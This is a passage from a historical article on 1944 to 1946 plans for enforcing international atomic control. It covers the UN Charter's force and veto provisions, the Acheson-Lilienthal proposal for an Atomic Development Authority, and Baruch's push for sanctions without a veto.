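# Postwar designs for an international force to enforce atomic control

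## The Charter's armed forces and the first atomic pledges, 1944 to January 1946

Between 1944 and 1948 the governments that won the Second World War worked on two plans for international coercion, neither of which took effect. Under the Charter of the United Nations (UN), member states would promise units of their armed forces to the UN Security Council, the eleven-state body responsible for keeping the peace, and the Council would send those units against an aggressor. The other plan followed the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. It would have swiftly punished violations of a treaty on the control of atomic energy, and no great power could have blocked the punishment.

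Both plans bear on the question of who would stop a state that broke a ban on atomic weapons, with what forces, and on whose order. The Charter gave a general answer, but its drafters had armies, fleets and ordinary bombers in mind. Fifty states signed it at San Francisco on 26 June 1945, three weeks before the first atomic test, and few of their delegates knew that the United States was building an atomic weapon. When governments turned to atomic control that autumn, the Charter contained the only enforcement machinery they had agreed on.

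### The example of the League

The UN's planners wanted above all to avoid a second League of Nations, the organisation that the victors of the First World War had founded to prevent another. The League's Covenant required members to cut off trade with any member that went to war in breach of it, and the League's Council could recommend what armed forces each should contribute. But each government judged for itself whether a breach had occurred, and the Council's recommendations on force were not binding. The League applied economic sanctions only once, after Italy invaded Ethiopia in 1935. According to a 1946 comparison of the two organisations by the American Historical Association, League members needed several months to work out a plan. They never stopped the sale of oil to Italy, which completed its conquest in May 1936.

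Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, told the San Francisco conference that the League had possessed neither rights nor power and had left aggressors alone to prepare for war. This view was common but open to question. White, in *The League of Nations, autonomy and collective security*, disputes the assumption that the League's legal design made it incapable of collective security, the arrangement by which all members act together against an attacker. In White's view, the League already had enough independence from its member states to provide it. If that is right, the problem was what governments were willing to do, which no redrafting could fix. The planners of 1944 blamed the League's design instead, and wanted a council that could give binding orders and forces ready to carry them out.

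### An international air force or national contingents

The boldest proposal for such forces was an international air force. The idea goes back to the years after the First World War. *World police for world peace* (2009) describes it as a pooling of sovereignty, in which a state would give up command of part or all of its air force to a supranational body, probably the League. Its supporters believed that air power was becoming the decisive force in world affairs. Bombers could also reach an aggressor without waiting for an army to assemble and march. The idea returned during the Second World War, when aviation became central to British and American campaigns for a postwar security organisation, according to *Air Power for a United Nations* (Zaidi, 2021).

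People used the term "international force" for quite different arrangements. An international body would recruit, pay and command a standing force. If the force were made up of national contingents, each state would keep its contingent within its own armed forces and promise to release it on call. The Spectator's *World Air Police*, an account from June 1944, included a scheme in which each European power would maintain an air contingent at home for use by an international authority, with shared aerodromes where the aircraft could gather in a crisis. It also quoted a June 1943 speech by Harold Balfour, a junior British air minister. Balfour accepted the need for a world police force but thought it should probably not be "internationally raised and owned". He wanted each of the Allies to pledge a share of its land, sea and air forces instead.

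The governments took Balfour's view. From August to October 1944, American, British, Soviet and Chinese delegations drafted the outline of the UN at Dumbarton Oaks, a mansion in Washington. The United States and Britain had ruled out a standing force before the serious bargaining began. President Franklin Roosevelt had said in June that he opposed both a superstate and an international police force, according to the newspaper report *American Victory*. Another report, *World Security League*, described a British memorandum that also rejected a police force. Britain proposed to expand the wartime committee of British and American chiefs of staff into a military staff for the new organisation. Only the Soviet delegation asked for an air corps of volunteers from the member states. Dominion's *Security Aims* (1944), a New Zealand press account, reported that officials did not expect Moscow to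 press the point very far.

They had judged correctly. Edward Stettinius, the American Under Secretary of State, discussed it privately with Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet ambassador, at Dumbarton Oaks. *Extracts From the Personal Diary of the Under Secretary of State (Stettinius)* records that Gromyko pictured each of the four powers placing aircraft and other forces at the council's disposal, so that the council could use them without waiting days for a government's permission. Stettinius asked whether he meant a new uniform, and special insignia on the aircraft, under an officer of the council. "Not at all," Gromyko replied. He agreed that British, Soviet and American aircraft would fly together under one Allied command, and he thought of troops and ships in the same way.

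On this evidence, Moscow wanted speed more than an international army. Speed was also harder for Washington to grant, because the American Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war. Stettinius told Gromyko that the American government would have to study any power that let the council use American forces at a moment's notice.

The American formula came from Admiral Willson in the military subcommittee. Each state would keep an agreed quota of air, sea and land forces ready to move as soon as the council ordered, and a warning order would set when they would pass under the council's command. Stettinius reported in *Progress Report on Dumbarton Oaks Conversations* that the British accepted this. The Soviet officers asked whether it excluded an air corps under the council's direct control. The Americans answered that their plan went further because it also included armies and navies.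 Stettinius also recorded that in September Gromyko told Roosevelt that the two sides meant the same thing and that he would drop the term "international air force" if the Americans seriously objected. The finished proposals used the phrase "national Air Force contingents".

The choice of national contingents let every government keep command of its own men. Press reports gave the loss of that command as one of the American objections to the Soviet plan. But pilots in a national contingent take their orders from home, so a government that disliked a decision of the Council could keep its aircraft on the ground, whatever it had promised. The states with the largest air forces would also supply most of the contingents, which left little force to use against one of them.

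### From a finding to the use of force: Articles 39 to 47

Under Article 39, in Chapter VII of the Charter, the Security Council determines whether there is a "threat to the peace, breach of the peace, or act of aggression", and then either recommends a response or orders one. The Charter does not define a threat, so the Council could treat a secret atomic bomb factory as one without waiting for an attack. Before doing either, the Council may call on the parties under Article 40 to take provisional measures, such as halting what they are doing. The San Francisco conference added this article with the League's experience in mind.

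Under Article 41, the Council may call on all members to apply sanctions without armed force, by breaking off trade, transport, communications and diplomatic relations with the offender, wholly or in part. If it considers that such measures "would be inadequate or have proved to be inadequate", Article 42 allows it to use air, sea or land forces for anything from a show of strength or a blockade to full military operations. The words "would be" allow the Council to use force without trying sanctions first. Enforcement action consists of the sanctions and armed force that the Council orders under this chapter, and members have agreed in Article 25 to carry out the Council's decisions.

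Article 43 was to supply the forces. Under it, all members undertake to make armed forces, assistance and facilities available to the Council on its call, including the right to move troops across their territory. They are to do so "in accordance with a special agreement or agreements", to be concluded later, which would fix the numbers and types of forces, their readiness and their general location. The Charter itself sets no figures. The Council was to open negotiations "as soon as possible" and conclude the agreements with single members or groups of members, but no state has ever concluded one.

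Each signatory also had to ratify its agreement through its own constitutional procedure. This was how the drafters got round the difficulty Stettinius had raised with Gromyko, since a parliament could consent once to a stated quota and would not have to debate every use of it while an aggressor advanced. Roosevelt had told Gromyko that he expected to win the argument in the Senate over the quick use of force. Congress accepted the principle in the United Nations Participation Act of December 1945. The act required Congress to approve any Article 43 agreement, but then allowed the president to supply the promised forces on the Council's call without a new vote.

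States without a seat on the Security Council wanted a say before it sent their soldiers to fight. Article 44 requires the Council, once it has decided to use force and before it calls up such a state's troops, to invite that state to take part in decisions on how to use them. Canada had a particular interest in this right because it was likely to contribute a good deal without having a permanent seat. The British government saw no danger of delay, because the invited state would vote only on the use of its own troops.

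Article 45 is what remained of the proposed international air force. It requires members to "hold immediately available national air-force contingents" for urgent combined action, at a strength that the Council sets within the limits of the agreements. At San Francisco, Australia objected that the article required only air forces to be kept this ready. According to Levin (2024), in *A Primer on Articles 43–47 of the U.N. Charter*, the British delegate replied that the wording merely stressed how quickly air power could act, and the Americans pointed out that the agreements could require the same readiness of other forces. Australia withdrew its objection on condition that the committee's final report include both readings.

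Under Articles 46 and 47, the Military Staff Committee helps the Council plan the use of force and, under the Council, has charge of the "strategic direction" of the forces at the Council's disposal. The Committee consists of the chiefs of staff, or their representatives, of the Council's five permanent members: China, France, the Soviet Union (now Russia), the United Kingdom and the United States. The drafters left the question of who would command the forces in the field to "be worked out subsequently". Gromyko and Stettinius had agreed on a single Allied command but had not said whose it would be.

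### Force without the Council's contingents: Articles 51 and 106

Two other articles allow force when the Council has no contingents or does not act. Article 51 preserves a state's right to defend itself, and other states' right to help it, "if an armed attack occurs", until the Council has taken the measures necessary to restore peace. The defenders must report their actions to the Council immediately but do not need a vote beforehand. In 1945 the British government read this to mean that members could rely on the right whenever the Council failed to act or did plainly too little. Levin notes that a Council with its own forces would act more often, which might limit the scope for self-defence.

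Article 51's weak point for atomic control is that it permits self-defence only after an armed attack. A government that learns of a rival's hidden bomb programme has not suffered such an attack, and if it waits for one, the first may be atomic.

Article 106, in Chapter XVII of the United Nations Charter, covers the period before enough Article 43 agreements are in force for the Security Council to take up its military duties. Until then, the five permanent members are to consult one another, and other members where necessary, with a view to joint action on the organisation's behalf. The idea came up late at Dumbarton Oaks, where Sir Alexander Cadogan, the chief British delegate, worried that the new rules might hinder enforcement of Germany's surrender. Stettinius reported on the eighteenth day that the delegations had tentatively agreed that the four powers and others able to help "should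 provide" whatever forces peace required. The final text is softer, since it obliges the five only to consult and gives no one any forces to command if they disagree.

### The veto

The hardest question at Dumbarton Oaks was how the Council should vote, and the conference did not settle it. The Americans and the British held that no state should vote on a dispute to which it was a party. Roosevelt compared this to a marital dispute, telling Gromyko that a husband and wife may each state their case but neither votes on it. Gromyko insisted throughout that the great powers must act unanimously or not at all. On 13 September a drafting group proposed a compromise, reprinted in *America at war! (1941–)*, that kept great-power unanimity for enforcement but barred a party to a dispute from voting on its peaceful settlement. Moscow did not accept this in time. In October Time's *Week of Oct. 4,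 1944* bluntly described the Soviet demand as a right to block action even when the blocking power was itself the aggressor.

Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin agreed at Yalta in February 1945 on a formula very close to the September compromise. China and France then accepted it. The formula and the Dumbarton Oaks draft together formed the basis of discussion at San Francisco, according to *A Commentary on the Charter of the United Nations*, the British government's account of the conference.

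*The Security Council*, a chapter of the United Nations' first yearbook, sets out the Council's original voting rule. Each of the eleven members had one vote. Procedural decisions needed any seven votes, while all other decisions needed seven votes "including the concurring votes of the permanent members". A decision to use force therefore required all five permanent members and at least two of the six elected ones. Five elected members voting together could also have blocked it, but a permanent member could do so alone, a power known as the veto. Since 1965 the Council has had fifteen members and the threshold has been nine votes, but the veto has not changed.

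A party to a dispute must abstain only from decisions under Chapter VI, on peaceful settlement, and from similar decisions about local disputes under Article 52. If a permanent member quarrels with a neighbour, it has no vote while the Council investigates the quarrel or recommends terms, and a decision needs the votes of the other four permanent members and three elected ones. Once the Council moves to Chapter VII, the member can vote again and can block a finding under Article 39, sanctions or the use of force against itself.

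Many delegations at San Francisco opposed this at first. The British government defended it on the grounds that the great powers would carry most of the burden of enforcement, and that nobody could take enforcement action against one of them without starting a major war. The government added that if matters reached that point, the UN would already have failed and members would have to act as seemed best. The Nation's *San Francisco Conference* similarly concluded that the Charter took no power away from those who already held it.

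The practical argument for the veto is strong, because a Security Council vote would not have made a war with the Soviet Union or the United States any smaller. But the veto was poorly suited to atomic weapons. In 1945 only the United States had the bomb, Britain had helped make it, and the Soviet Union was the country most likely to build the next one. All three had vetoes, so the Charter's machinery could be used against a small state that broke an atomic ban, but not against the states that were in a position to break one. Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the atomic talks, attacked the veto for this reason in June 1946.

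### Fissile material

A ban on atomic bombs would mostly have to police fissile material, which is uranium or plutonium in a form that can sustain a chain reaction in a bomb. In this reaction, a neutron splits a heavy atom, releasing more neutrons that split further atoms. Mined uranium is unsuitable because over 99 per cent of it is uranium-238, which does not keep the reaction going, and only about 0.7 per cent is uranium-235, which does. The two are chemically alike but differ slightly in weight, so a plant has to enrich the uranium by using that difference to separate them, for example by pumping uranium gas through thousands of porous barriers. Plutonium hardly exists in nature. A reactor makes it from uranium-238, and chemists then have to extract it from intensely radioactive fuel.

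Enriching uranium and producing plutonium both require large, costly plants. The American wartime project spent most of its money on its factories at Oak Ridge and Hanford, and far less on the laboratory at Los Alamos that designed the weapons. The Hiroshima bomb held about 64 kilograms of enriched uranium and the Nagasaki bomb about 6 kilograms of plutonium. A country that already has that much material can do the remaining work in buildings that are much easier to hide, so making the material is the hard step and the natural place for controls.

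The same kinds of plant can serve peaceful purposes or help make bombs. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, an American study of early 1946, called the two lines of development "in much of their course interchangeable and interdependent" (Atomic Archive). A government could therefore go a long way towards a bomb without breaking any promise, and then decide to build one.

### The atomic pledges

After August 1945, the campaigners who had wanted an international air force replaced aviation with atomic energy in their plans for world order (Zaidi, Cambridge Blog). Governments moved nearly as fast. On 15 November 1945 President Harry Truman read a declaration to reporters at the White House, with the prime ministers of Britain and Canada, Clement Attlee and Mackenzie King, beside him (transcript, Truman Library, 1945). The three countries declared that there was no adequate military defence against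 the new weapons and that no nation could keep a monopoly of them. They offered to exchange basic science with any country that did the same, but would withhold details of industrial production until the world had "effective enforceable safeguards" against the use of atomic energy for destruction.

In the third paragraph, the three leaders conceded that no system of safeguards would "of itself provide an effective guarantee" against the making of atomic weapons by a nation bent on aggression. The British text in Hansard (1945), the record of Parliament, gives a reason in the same sentence: the military use of atomic energy depends largely on the same methods and processes as its industrial use. Inspectors could therefore give at most a warning, which would help only if somebody acted on it. In the declaration, the leaders did not say who should act. They asked nations to support the UN and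 extend its authority, and they proposed a UN commission to work out the rest in stages, each of which was to build the confidence needed for the next.

That commission required Soviet agreement. The American, British and Soviet foreign ministers met in Moscow in December 1945 and decided to sponsor a resolution together, inviting France, China and Canada to join them. They kept the tasks that the November declaration had proposed, but the declaration had not made clear which part of the UN the commission would answer to. The ministers chose the Security Council for all matters affecting security, rather than the General Assembly, where every member has one vote and nobody has a veto. The atomic talks were therefore subject to the veto from the start.

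The General Assembly adopted the resolution on 24 January 1946 and thereby created the UN Atomic Energy Commission, with a seat for each of the Council's eleven members and one for Canada when it was not on the Council. The Commission was to make specific proposals:

- for the exchange of basic scientific information between all nations for peaceful ends;
- for control of atomic energy to the extent necessary to ensure that its use was only peaceful;
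- for ridding every country's arsenal of atomic bombs and of any other major weapon that could serve for mass destruction;
- for effective safeguards, "by way of inspection and other means", to protect states that complied against the violations and evasions of others.

The list does not include punishment, unless "other means" covers it. The Atomic Energy Commission could not issue orders. It reported to the Security Council, where decisions required seven votes, including those of all five permanent members. The day after the Assembly voted, the Council adopted its instructions to the Military Staff Committee, whose officers were to organise the Charter's forces. They first met in London on 3 February, but the Atomic Energy Commission did not meet until 14 June.

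## The Acheson-Lilienthal report: control by ownership, January to March 1946

On 7 January 1946, shortly before the General Assembly created the Atomic Energy Commission, the American Secretary of State, James Byrnes, appointed a committee to study what safeguards the United States should seek in that commission. Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, chaired it. The other members were Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who had organised much of American wartime science; General Leslie Groves, the head of the atomic bomb project; and John McCloy, a former Assistant Secretary of War. The committee decided it first needed a full study of the facts, and on 23 January it appointed five consultants to write one.

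David Lilienthal led the consultants. He ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that built dams and power stations. The other four were the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory, and three company executives: Chester Barnard of New Jersey Bell Telephone, Charles Thomas of the chemical firm Monsanto and Harry Winne of General Electric. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) described more than seven weeks of almost full-time work, including visits to Oak Ridge and Los Alamos. They had expected only to list alternatives and their strengths and weaknesses, but after a month all five agreed on the essentials of one plan. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, the consultants followed Oppenheimer's lead. In *The Race to Nonproliferation*, Summerscales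 (2026) names him as the report's primary author.

The board dated its work 16 March. The State Department published it on 28 March as a basis for discussion, not as American policy.

### Why a ban or inspection would fail

The simplest proposal of 1945 was for governments to outlaw atomic bombs but keep their atomic industries. Barnard and his fellow consultants rejected it because peaceful and military plants were so alike that countries would have only each other's word that they were not making bombs. Countries would hesitate to rely on that word because the bomb was so effective in a surprise attack. The consultants concluded that fear of such an attack would break down confidence in the treaty.

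The board decided unanimously that inspection, the usual remedy and its own starting point, could not be the main safeguard while governments ran the plants. The reasons were partly technical. Inspectors would have to watch every stage from the mine to the weapon, because no single checkpoint was reliable enough, and they would have to know as much as the engineers they were watching. People who only inspect soon fall behind in a changing field. The consultants wrote that "one cannot look intelligently for a factory" if one has never heard of the principle on which it works.

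The consultants gave more weight to the human difficulties. Guarding against theft at a single uranium enrichment plant would take an estimated 300 inspectors, who would check meters and accounts, question staff of every rank and keep track of where scientists, and probably students, were working. The consultants thought Americans would hate this as much as anyone. They doubted able scientists would want such a job, and suggested it might attract the sort of man who had once joined Prohibition squads. They also considered bribery, threats and accusations unavoidable. The countries under inspection would still be competing for uranium, and each would have a motive to cheat simply because it feared the others were cheating.

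The consultants still considered inspection vital, but wanted to leave inspectors much less to look for.

### The Atomic Development Authority

The Acheson-Lilienthal report proposed giving an international agency, the Atomic Development Authority, the sole right to carry out dangerous atomic work anywhere in the world. Governments and companies would do the rest under licence. The summary that Atomic Archive reproduces describes the Authority as a subsidiary agency of the UN with its own charter and an international staff. The consultants suggested that the Security Council might oversee it, much as congressional committees oversee federal agencies.

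The Authority's first job would be to control raw materials. Without uranium nobody could release atomic energy on a useful scale. Thorium, a somewhat more common metal, cannot sustain a chain reaction alone, but a reactor that starts with enough uranium can turn thorium into an atomic explosive. The Authority would therefore own or lease every useful deposit of both metals, run the mines and refineries, and keep surveying for new ores. The consultants believed that rich ores occurred only under special geological conditions, which would limit the area to be watched. But by the 1950s, as Summerscales notes, uranium had proved more abundant than expected, and control of the mines was no longer workable.

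The Authority would also build and run the enrichment plants and the reactors that make plutonium. It could supply the large amount of heat from these reactors to the host country as steam or electricity. It would have its own laboratories and would even study atomic explosives, because staff who knew less than the people looking for a new route to the bomb would be unlikely to recognise one. The consultants hoped that research and construction would attract better scientists than police work could.

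The Authority would deal with national programmes mainly through licensing. It would keep ownership of all fissile material and lease some of it to governments for approved reactors. Its engineers would review the designs, visit the sites and give advice, and in doing so would learn what was happening there. Only the control of raw materials would need systematic inspection. If the Authority suspected a site that it had no right to enter, it might put its evidence to an international court, which could ask the government to grant access. The consultants suggested this for further study and did not explain what would follow if the government refused.

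### Safe and dangerous activities

The plan depended on a line between work that only the Authority could do and work that governments could do under licence. The consultants divided the making of a bomb into three problems: getting the raw material, turning it into enough fissile material of the right quality, and building the weapon. They classed an activity as dangerous if it solved any one of these problems, or could do so after minor changes, even if it was useless without the other two. The dangerous list covered:

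- prospecting for, mining and refining uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium;
- enriching uranium;
- running reactors that make plutonium, and the plants that extract it;
- research on atomic explosives.

The use of radioactive tracers in science and medicine was the most clearly safe activity. Small research reactors also qualified, since their power would be too low to make a militarily useful amount of plutonium. Large power reactors, of 100,000 to 1,000,000 kilowatts, were a marginal case. The consultants would allow them only with specially treated fuel, some supervision and a design that left no room for extra uranium or thorium, which the reactor could turn into new explosive material.

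Even so, a national power industry would depend on the Authority, because only dangerous plants could make the fuel for safe ones. The consultants calculated that each kilowatt from a safe reactor would require about one kilowatt from a dangerous one, so roughly half of all atomic power would remain an international monopoly. They also expected the line between safe and dangerous activities to move as knowledge advanced. They asked how the Authority could take back an activity that governments already carried on if it later proved dangerous, but left the question open.

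### Denaturing and the correction of 9 April

The special treatment of the fuel, called denaturing, consists of mixing a fissile material with another isotope of the same element, which has the same chemistry but a different atomic weight. The mixture is much less suitable for bombs but still usable in a reactor. Ordinary chemistry cannot separate the isotopes, so a government that wanted to recover the explosive would need a separation plant like those at Oak Ridge, though smaller.

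Some readers took this to mean that denatured fuel was harmless. Groves then called together scientists from the bomb project, and the State Department issued their statement on 9 April. The copy at Atomic Archive has twelve signatures, including those of Oppenheimer and Thomas, who had served on the board. The scientists pointed out that the board had never claimed that denaturing alone was an adequate safeguard. Some denatured materials could still make a weapon, though a far less effective one. Building a separation plant and processing enough material for a significant number of bombs would probably take one to three years, but a government that already had such a plant would need only months. They thought it unwise to count on even a year's delay without reasonable assurance that no such plants existed.

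This made denaturing much less of an independent safeguard. It would provide a long delay only if nobody had a hidden separation plant, so it depended on the Authority's ability to find one.

### How a danger signal works

Suppose a government builds its own uranium enrichment plant, which is legal under a treaty that bans only bombs. The government says it needs fuel for power stations, which may be true. Inspectors measure the uranium that goes in and comes out, and one year they find less than they expected. The government blames faulty meters or material stuck in the pipes. Other governments then have to decide whether to believe this or to suspect that the uranium was taken for a bomb, and they may well disagree.

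Under the Authority's monopoly, nobody would have to establish why a government had built a plant. In the chapter on the Authority's functions, which Atomic Archive reproduces, the consultants explained that "it is not the motive but the operation which is illegal". A government's plant would prove the violation, because only the Authority could lawfully build one. A photograph of it or the word of an engineer who had worked there could be enough. Unexplained demand for electricity would at least show where to look, since the Oak Ridge plants used enormous amounts. The government would also need uranium from outside the Authority's control, and opening a mine to get it would itself be a danger signal.

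Under the rule, a plant is easy to judge once found, but it may be hard to find. The consultants admitted that camouflage or a remote location could make a single site much harder to detect, but argued that nobody could hide the whole effort from the mine to the bomb. This was reasonable while enrichment required buildings on the scale of Oak Ridge, but the consultants themselves remarked that no law of nature required the plants to be so large. A smaller and more economical method would make violations harder to discover.

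### Guarding the plants

Each of the Authority's own plants would stand on the territory of a country with an army, and the consultants did not think the Authority could defend the plants against that country. They wrote in the passage on plant location in Section III, which Atomic Archive reproduces, that a UN military guard might be desirable, but that "at most, it could be little more than a token".

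The consultants proposed a strategic balance instead of a force. The charter would distribute plants and stockpiles among countries so that a government that seized those on its own soil would gain no decisive lead over others with similar plants on theirs. The Authority would also keep stocks small, denature them where it could, and choose plant designs that were hard to convert to bomb-making. The consultants wanted this protection to hold even if the Authority or the UN collapsed.

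In a hypothetical case, four countries each have an enrichment plant, some plutonium reactors and a small stock of denatured material. The army of one country expels the Authority's staff, and the other three learn of it at once and understand why. The first country has plants and material but no bombs, and the consultants estimate that it needs "a year or more" to make enough to have an important influence on a war. The other three can take over the plants on their own soil and begin the same work, or they can attack with conventional forces before any bombs are ready.

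The April statement makes this example less reassuring, because undoing denaturing takes a plant of the same general type as the enrichment plant the first country has just captured. If its engineers could adapt the plant quickly, they might have some bombs within months. A government that planned the seizure could also train weapon designers and prepare the other parts of the bomb in secret, while its neighbours started from nothing. Small stockpiles would limit the number of early bombs but would not remove the advantage of preparation.

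Warning time, the interval between a detectable violation and the violator's first usable bomb, therefore varied a good deal with the starting point. The consultants and the April scientists gave these estimates for different numbers of weapons, and a single bomb might come sooner.

| What the government does or has | Estimated time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Diverts the fuel of one licensed power reactor | Two or three years | A small number of weapons |
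| Seizes the Authority's plants on its soil | A year or more | Enough weapons to influence a war |
| Builds and uses a plant to undo denaturing | One to three years | Material for a significant number of bombs |
| Already has such a plant, ready to run | Some months | Significant bomb production |

Another limit of strategic balance was that it directly protected only countries with plants. A country without any would have to hope that one of the others came to its aid. If all the host countries responded to a seizure by taking over the plants on their territory, they would start an atomic arms race from roughly equal positions. That would be better than a surprise attack by the only country with bombs, but it would fall far short of enforcing the treaty.

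### The silence on sanctions

The consultants wrote that "without international enforcement no system of security holds any real hope at all". Yet they proposed no penalties for a violator and did not decide who should impose them. According to the Department of Energy, the omission was deliberate, to avoid terms that suggested mistrust of the Soviet Union. This is probably partly true, since the consultants disliked writing about the stages of the transition for much the same reason. But they openly discussed evasion, bad faith and the seizure of plants, so a paragraph on sanctions would have added little offence.

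The consultants also avoided recommending sanctions because Conant had told them at the outset that these were a matter for the Security Council, and one member of the board thought it would be presumptuous for technical consultants to advise on them. Their design also reduced the need for such recommendations, since a strategic balance meant to survive the collapse of the UN could not depend on a Council vote. The consultants hoped for good faith, but they spread the plants among countries because a host government might one day break its word, so Summerscales's description of their approach as regulation based on trust seems only half right.

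A warning would still help only if other governments acted on it. The consultants wanted danger signals to come early enough for countries to act "alone or in concert", but left the action to them. The League of Nations' record gave little reason to expect that they would act. Italy invaded Ethiopia openly, yet League members never stopped the sale of oil to Italy. A violator that was a permanent member of the Security Council could also veto enforcement action, and Article 51 of the UN Charter permits self-defence only after an armed attack.

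The consultants attached great importance to signals that were "clear, simple, and vivid" because of their effect on public opinion. A clear signal makes delay harder to excuse, since a government facing an obvious violation cannot put off a decision by asking for another inspection, but it can still decide to do nothing. Baruch, who thought the warning might be as short as three months, wanted the treaty to fix the punishment in advance.

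### The transition by stages

The Authority's protections would work fully only once it was running plants in many countries. In March 1946 the United States had all the atomic bombs and all the large plants that made material for them. The board's first draft contained little about the transition, and Acheson's committee insisted on more. Bush pointed out that the United States was demobilising while the Soviet Union kept large armies, so giving up the bomb in a single step would leave the Soviet Union with the stronger forces. Groves wanted explicit stages so that Americans would know their position if another government double-crossed them. The board reluctantly added a section on the transition, worried that it would imply distrust.

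The Acheson-Lilienthal report fixed only the first steps of the transition to international control. The Authority would begin by surveying raw materials and bringing them under its control, since everything else depended on this, and would soon set up its first laboratories. Governments would negotiate when to hand over or close the American plants, stockpiles, bombs and weapons laboratory. In the section on the transition, which Atomic Archive reproduces, the consultants argued that this timetable would affect whether governments accepted the plan but not whether it could work.

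Information would also pass in stages. In its covering letter to the work of Barnard and colleagues, Acheson's committee described four:

- during the UN talks and the debates on ratification, enough theory for governments to judge the plan;
- once the Authority existed, most of the remaining scientific knowledge;
- when it was ready to run plants, the industrial know-how;
- at the last stage, when it took up research on explosives, the construction of the bomb.

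The committee estimated that the first disclosure might shorten a well-equipped country's five-year bomb programme by as much as a year. It also stressed that the plan did not require the United States to stop making bombs when it proposed the Authority, or even when the Authority began operating. The United States would have to stop at some stage, but the committee left the date to the American government.

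The order of steps was contentious because each side would give up different things at different times. The Soviet Union would have to admit foreign geologists and accept international control of its uranium early. The United States would accept the same control of its raw materials and share some theory, but could keep its plants and bombs until later. The consultants assured their American readers that if the plan broke down partway through, the United States would be "in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons", which a Soviet official could read as a reason to refuse.

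Americans also worried about sharing atomic secrets, because a government can keep a factory until the last moment but cannot take back a secret. The consultants replied that the monopoly would end anyway and that the situation would change profoundly within five to twenty years. The Los Alamos historian Nic Lewis told Summerscales that control of uranium caused little controversy in the United States, but that giving up the bombs and sharing secrets with the Soviet Union were much more controversial.

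The early stages would also lack the strategic balance meant to replace an international force, because that balance required plants in several countries, which would take years to build. The consultants acknowledged that other nations then had no security against atomic attack except America's peaceful purposes or secret atomic programmes of their own. The Soviet Union would therefore have to begin by relying on a rival's good faith, though the consultants had rejected a simple ban on atomic bombs because it asked every country to do the same.

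## Baruch's demand for punishment without a veto, April to June 1946

On 17 March 1946, the day Acheson's committee sent the consultants' plan to Byrnes, Truman asked Bernard Baruch to lead the American side in the UN Atomic Energy Commission, according to *International Control*, a history from the Department of Energy's Office of Scientific and Technical Information. Baruch was a 75-year-old financier who had advised presidents of both parties. His appointment had more to do with Congress than with atomic energy, because any treaty would need the Senate's consent and many members of Congress were reluctant to release atomic information. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu 1972), a study for a House subcommittee, suggested that the administration hoped a man whom Congress trusted would give it more room to negotiate. The chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee agreed to confirm him without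 a hearing, but only after Baruch had promised in writing not to disclose anything without safeguards or conclude any agreement without Congress.

Baruch resented the publication of the Acheson-Lilienthal report because he would be a "messenger boy" if people took it for American policy. After talks with Truman and Byrnes, he was satisfied that his views would count, though he and Truman later disagreed about how much power he had received. He asked Acheson's committee and the consultants to stay on as advisers, but they declined, partly because they wanted to be free to oppose him in public. His closest aides were businessmen, including the bankers John Hancock and Ferdinand Eberstadt. Hancock thought scientists carried the rigidity of their work into politics.

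At first Baruch wanted to negotiate the abolition of all weapons. Byrnes told him this would be "a serious mistake", and a member of the Senate's atomic energy committee advised him to "stick to his knitting". He did not give up the idea entirely. On 24 May he wrote to seven senior officers asking for their views on atomic control and on how to outlaw war, according to an editorial note to Admiral William Leahy's reply. Wu suggests that Baruch, once Byrnes had confined him to atomic energy, may have looked for the same security in strict punishments. She also points to growing American distrust of the Soviet Union, which had used its veto often in the Security Council's first months.

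### The dispute over sanctions

On 5 April Oppenheimer went through the report with members of the delegation at Baruch's home. Hancock noted in *Memorandum of Conversation* that Oppenheimer had great faith that the American people would act quickly if a foreign country broke the agreement. Hancock did not share this faith. He wrote that everyone had known Germany and Japan were rearming, yet other countries had not prepared, and he doubted that the United States would have gone to war even with official proof. He thought an atomic attack on a country merely for breaking the rules would put a heavy strain on Americans' "moral fibre", and he called this "the crux of the issue before us".

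Hancock's example counts against relying on a penalty clause as well as against relying on a warning. Germany had rearmed in breach of the Treaty of Versailles, and the victors who had written the treaty did not enforce it while Germany was still weak.

Acheson's committee and the consultants unanimously opposed putting sanctions in the plan when they met Baruch's delegation. Wu reports that they apparently thought sanctions would not work in the political conditions of 1946. The delegation replied that without penalties the plan was only a warning device. Lilienthal agreed, but he and Acheson argued that absolute security was impossible, so a good warning was the most that any plan could provide.

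Baruch put the warning at three months to a year, which he thought too short to be of much use, and he expected new technology to shorten it further. Wu could not establish where Baruch got the figure. Baruch considered penalties indispensable and accepted that they would force the United States to confront the veto, because the ultimate penalty might be war.

The consultants expected war too. One member of the group imagined the ruler of "Ruritania" seizing a plant, and the other countries attacking it with conventional weapons before he had a bomb. The two sides therefore agreed that a serious violation would probably end in war, but disagreed about whether a promise made in advance would make other countries more likely to fight.

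Oppenheimer and Baruch also had different hopes for the plan. In *International Control of Atomic Energy*, Oppenheimer (1948) recalled that control had seemed possible only if people from many nations worked closely together. He and others had hoped that this work would decisively change Soviet policy. He had told Hancock that the plan was incompatible with the Soviet system as it then stood, and that the United States should make an honourable offer to find out whether Moscow was willing to cooperate. Requiring Moscow to give up its veto first would make this a much harder test. Baruch wanted a treaty that would protect the United States even if Soviet policy did not change.

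Baruch also consulted the military. General Dwight Eisenhower and Admiral Chester Nimitz doubted that sanctions would be effective or acceptable, while General Carl Spaatz of the air forces favoured them. Their opinions did not influence the decision. Baruch kept pressing Byrnes, and Truman eventually approved both the penalties and the removal of the veto over them. On 12 June, two days before the Commission opened, Baruch briefed the Senate's atomic energy committee, whose members seemed to welcome the plan.

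Baruch's demand for punishment without a veto reversed the American position of the previous year. At San Francisco the United States had firmly supported the veto, in part because the administration would not let others send American forces into action without its consent. Some officials remained uneasy about the change. In late June, Doyle wrote to Acheson that the talks should keep to the functions of the Authority and that it seemed unwise "even to branch out to the enforcement problem now" (*Memorandum by Mr. James E. Doyle*, 1946).

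### The speech of 14 June

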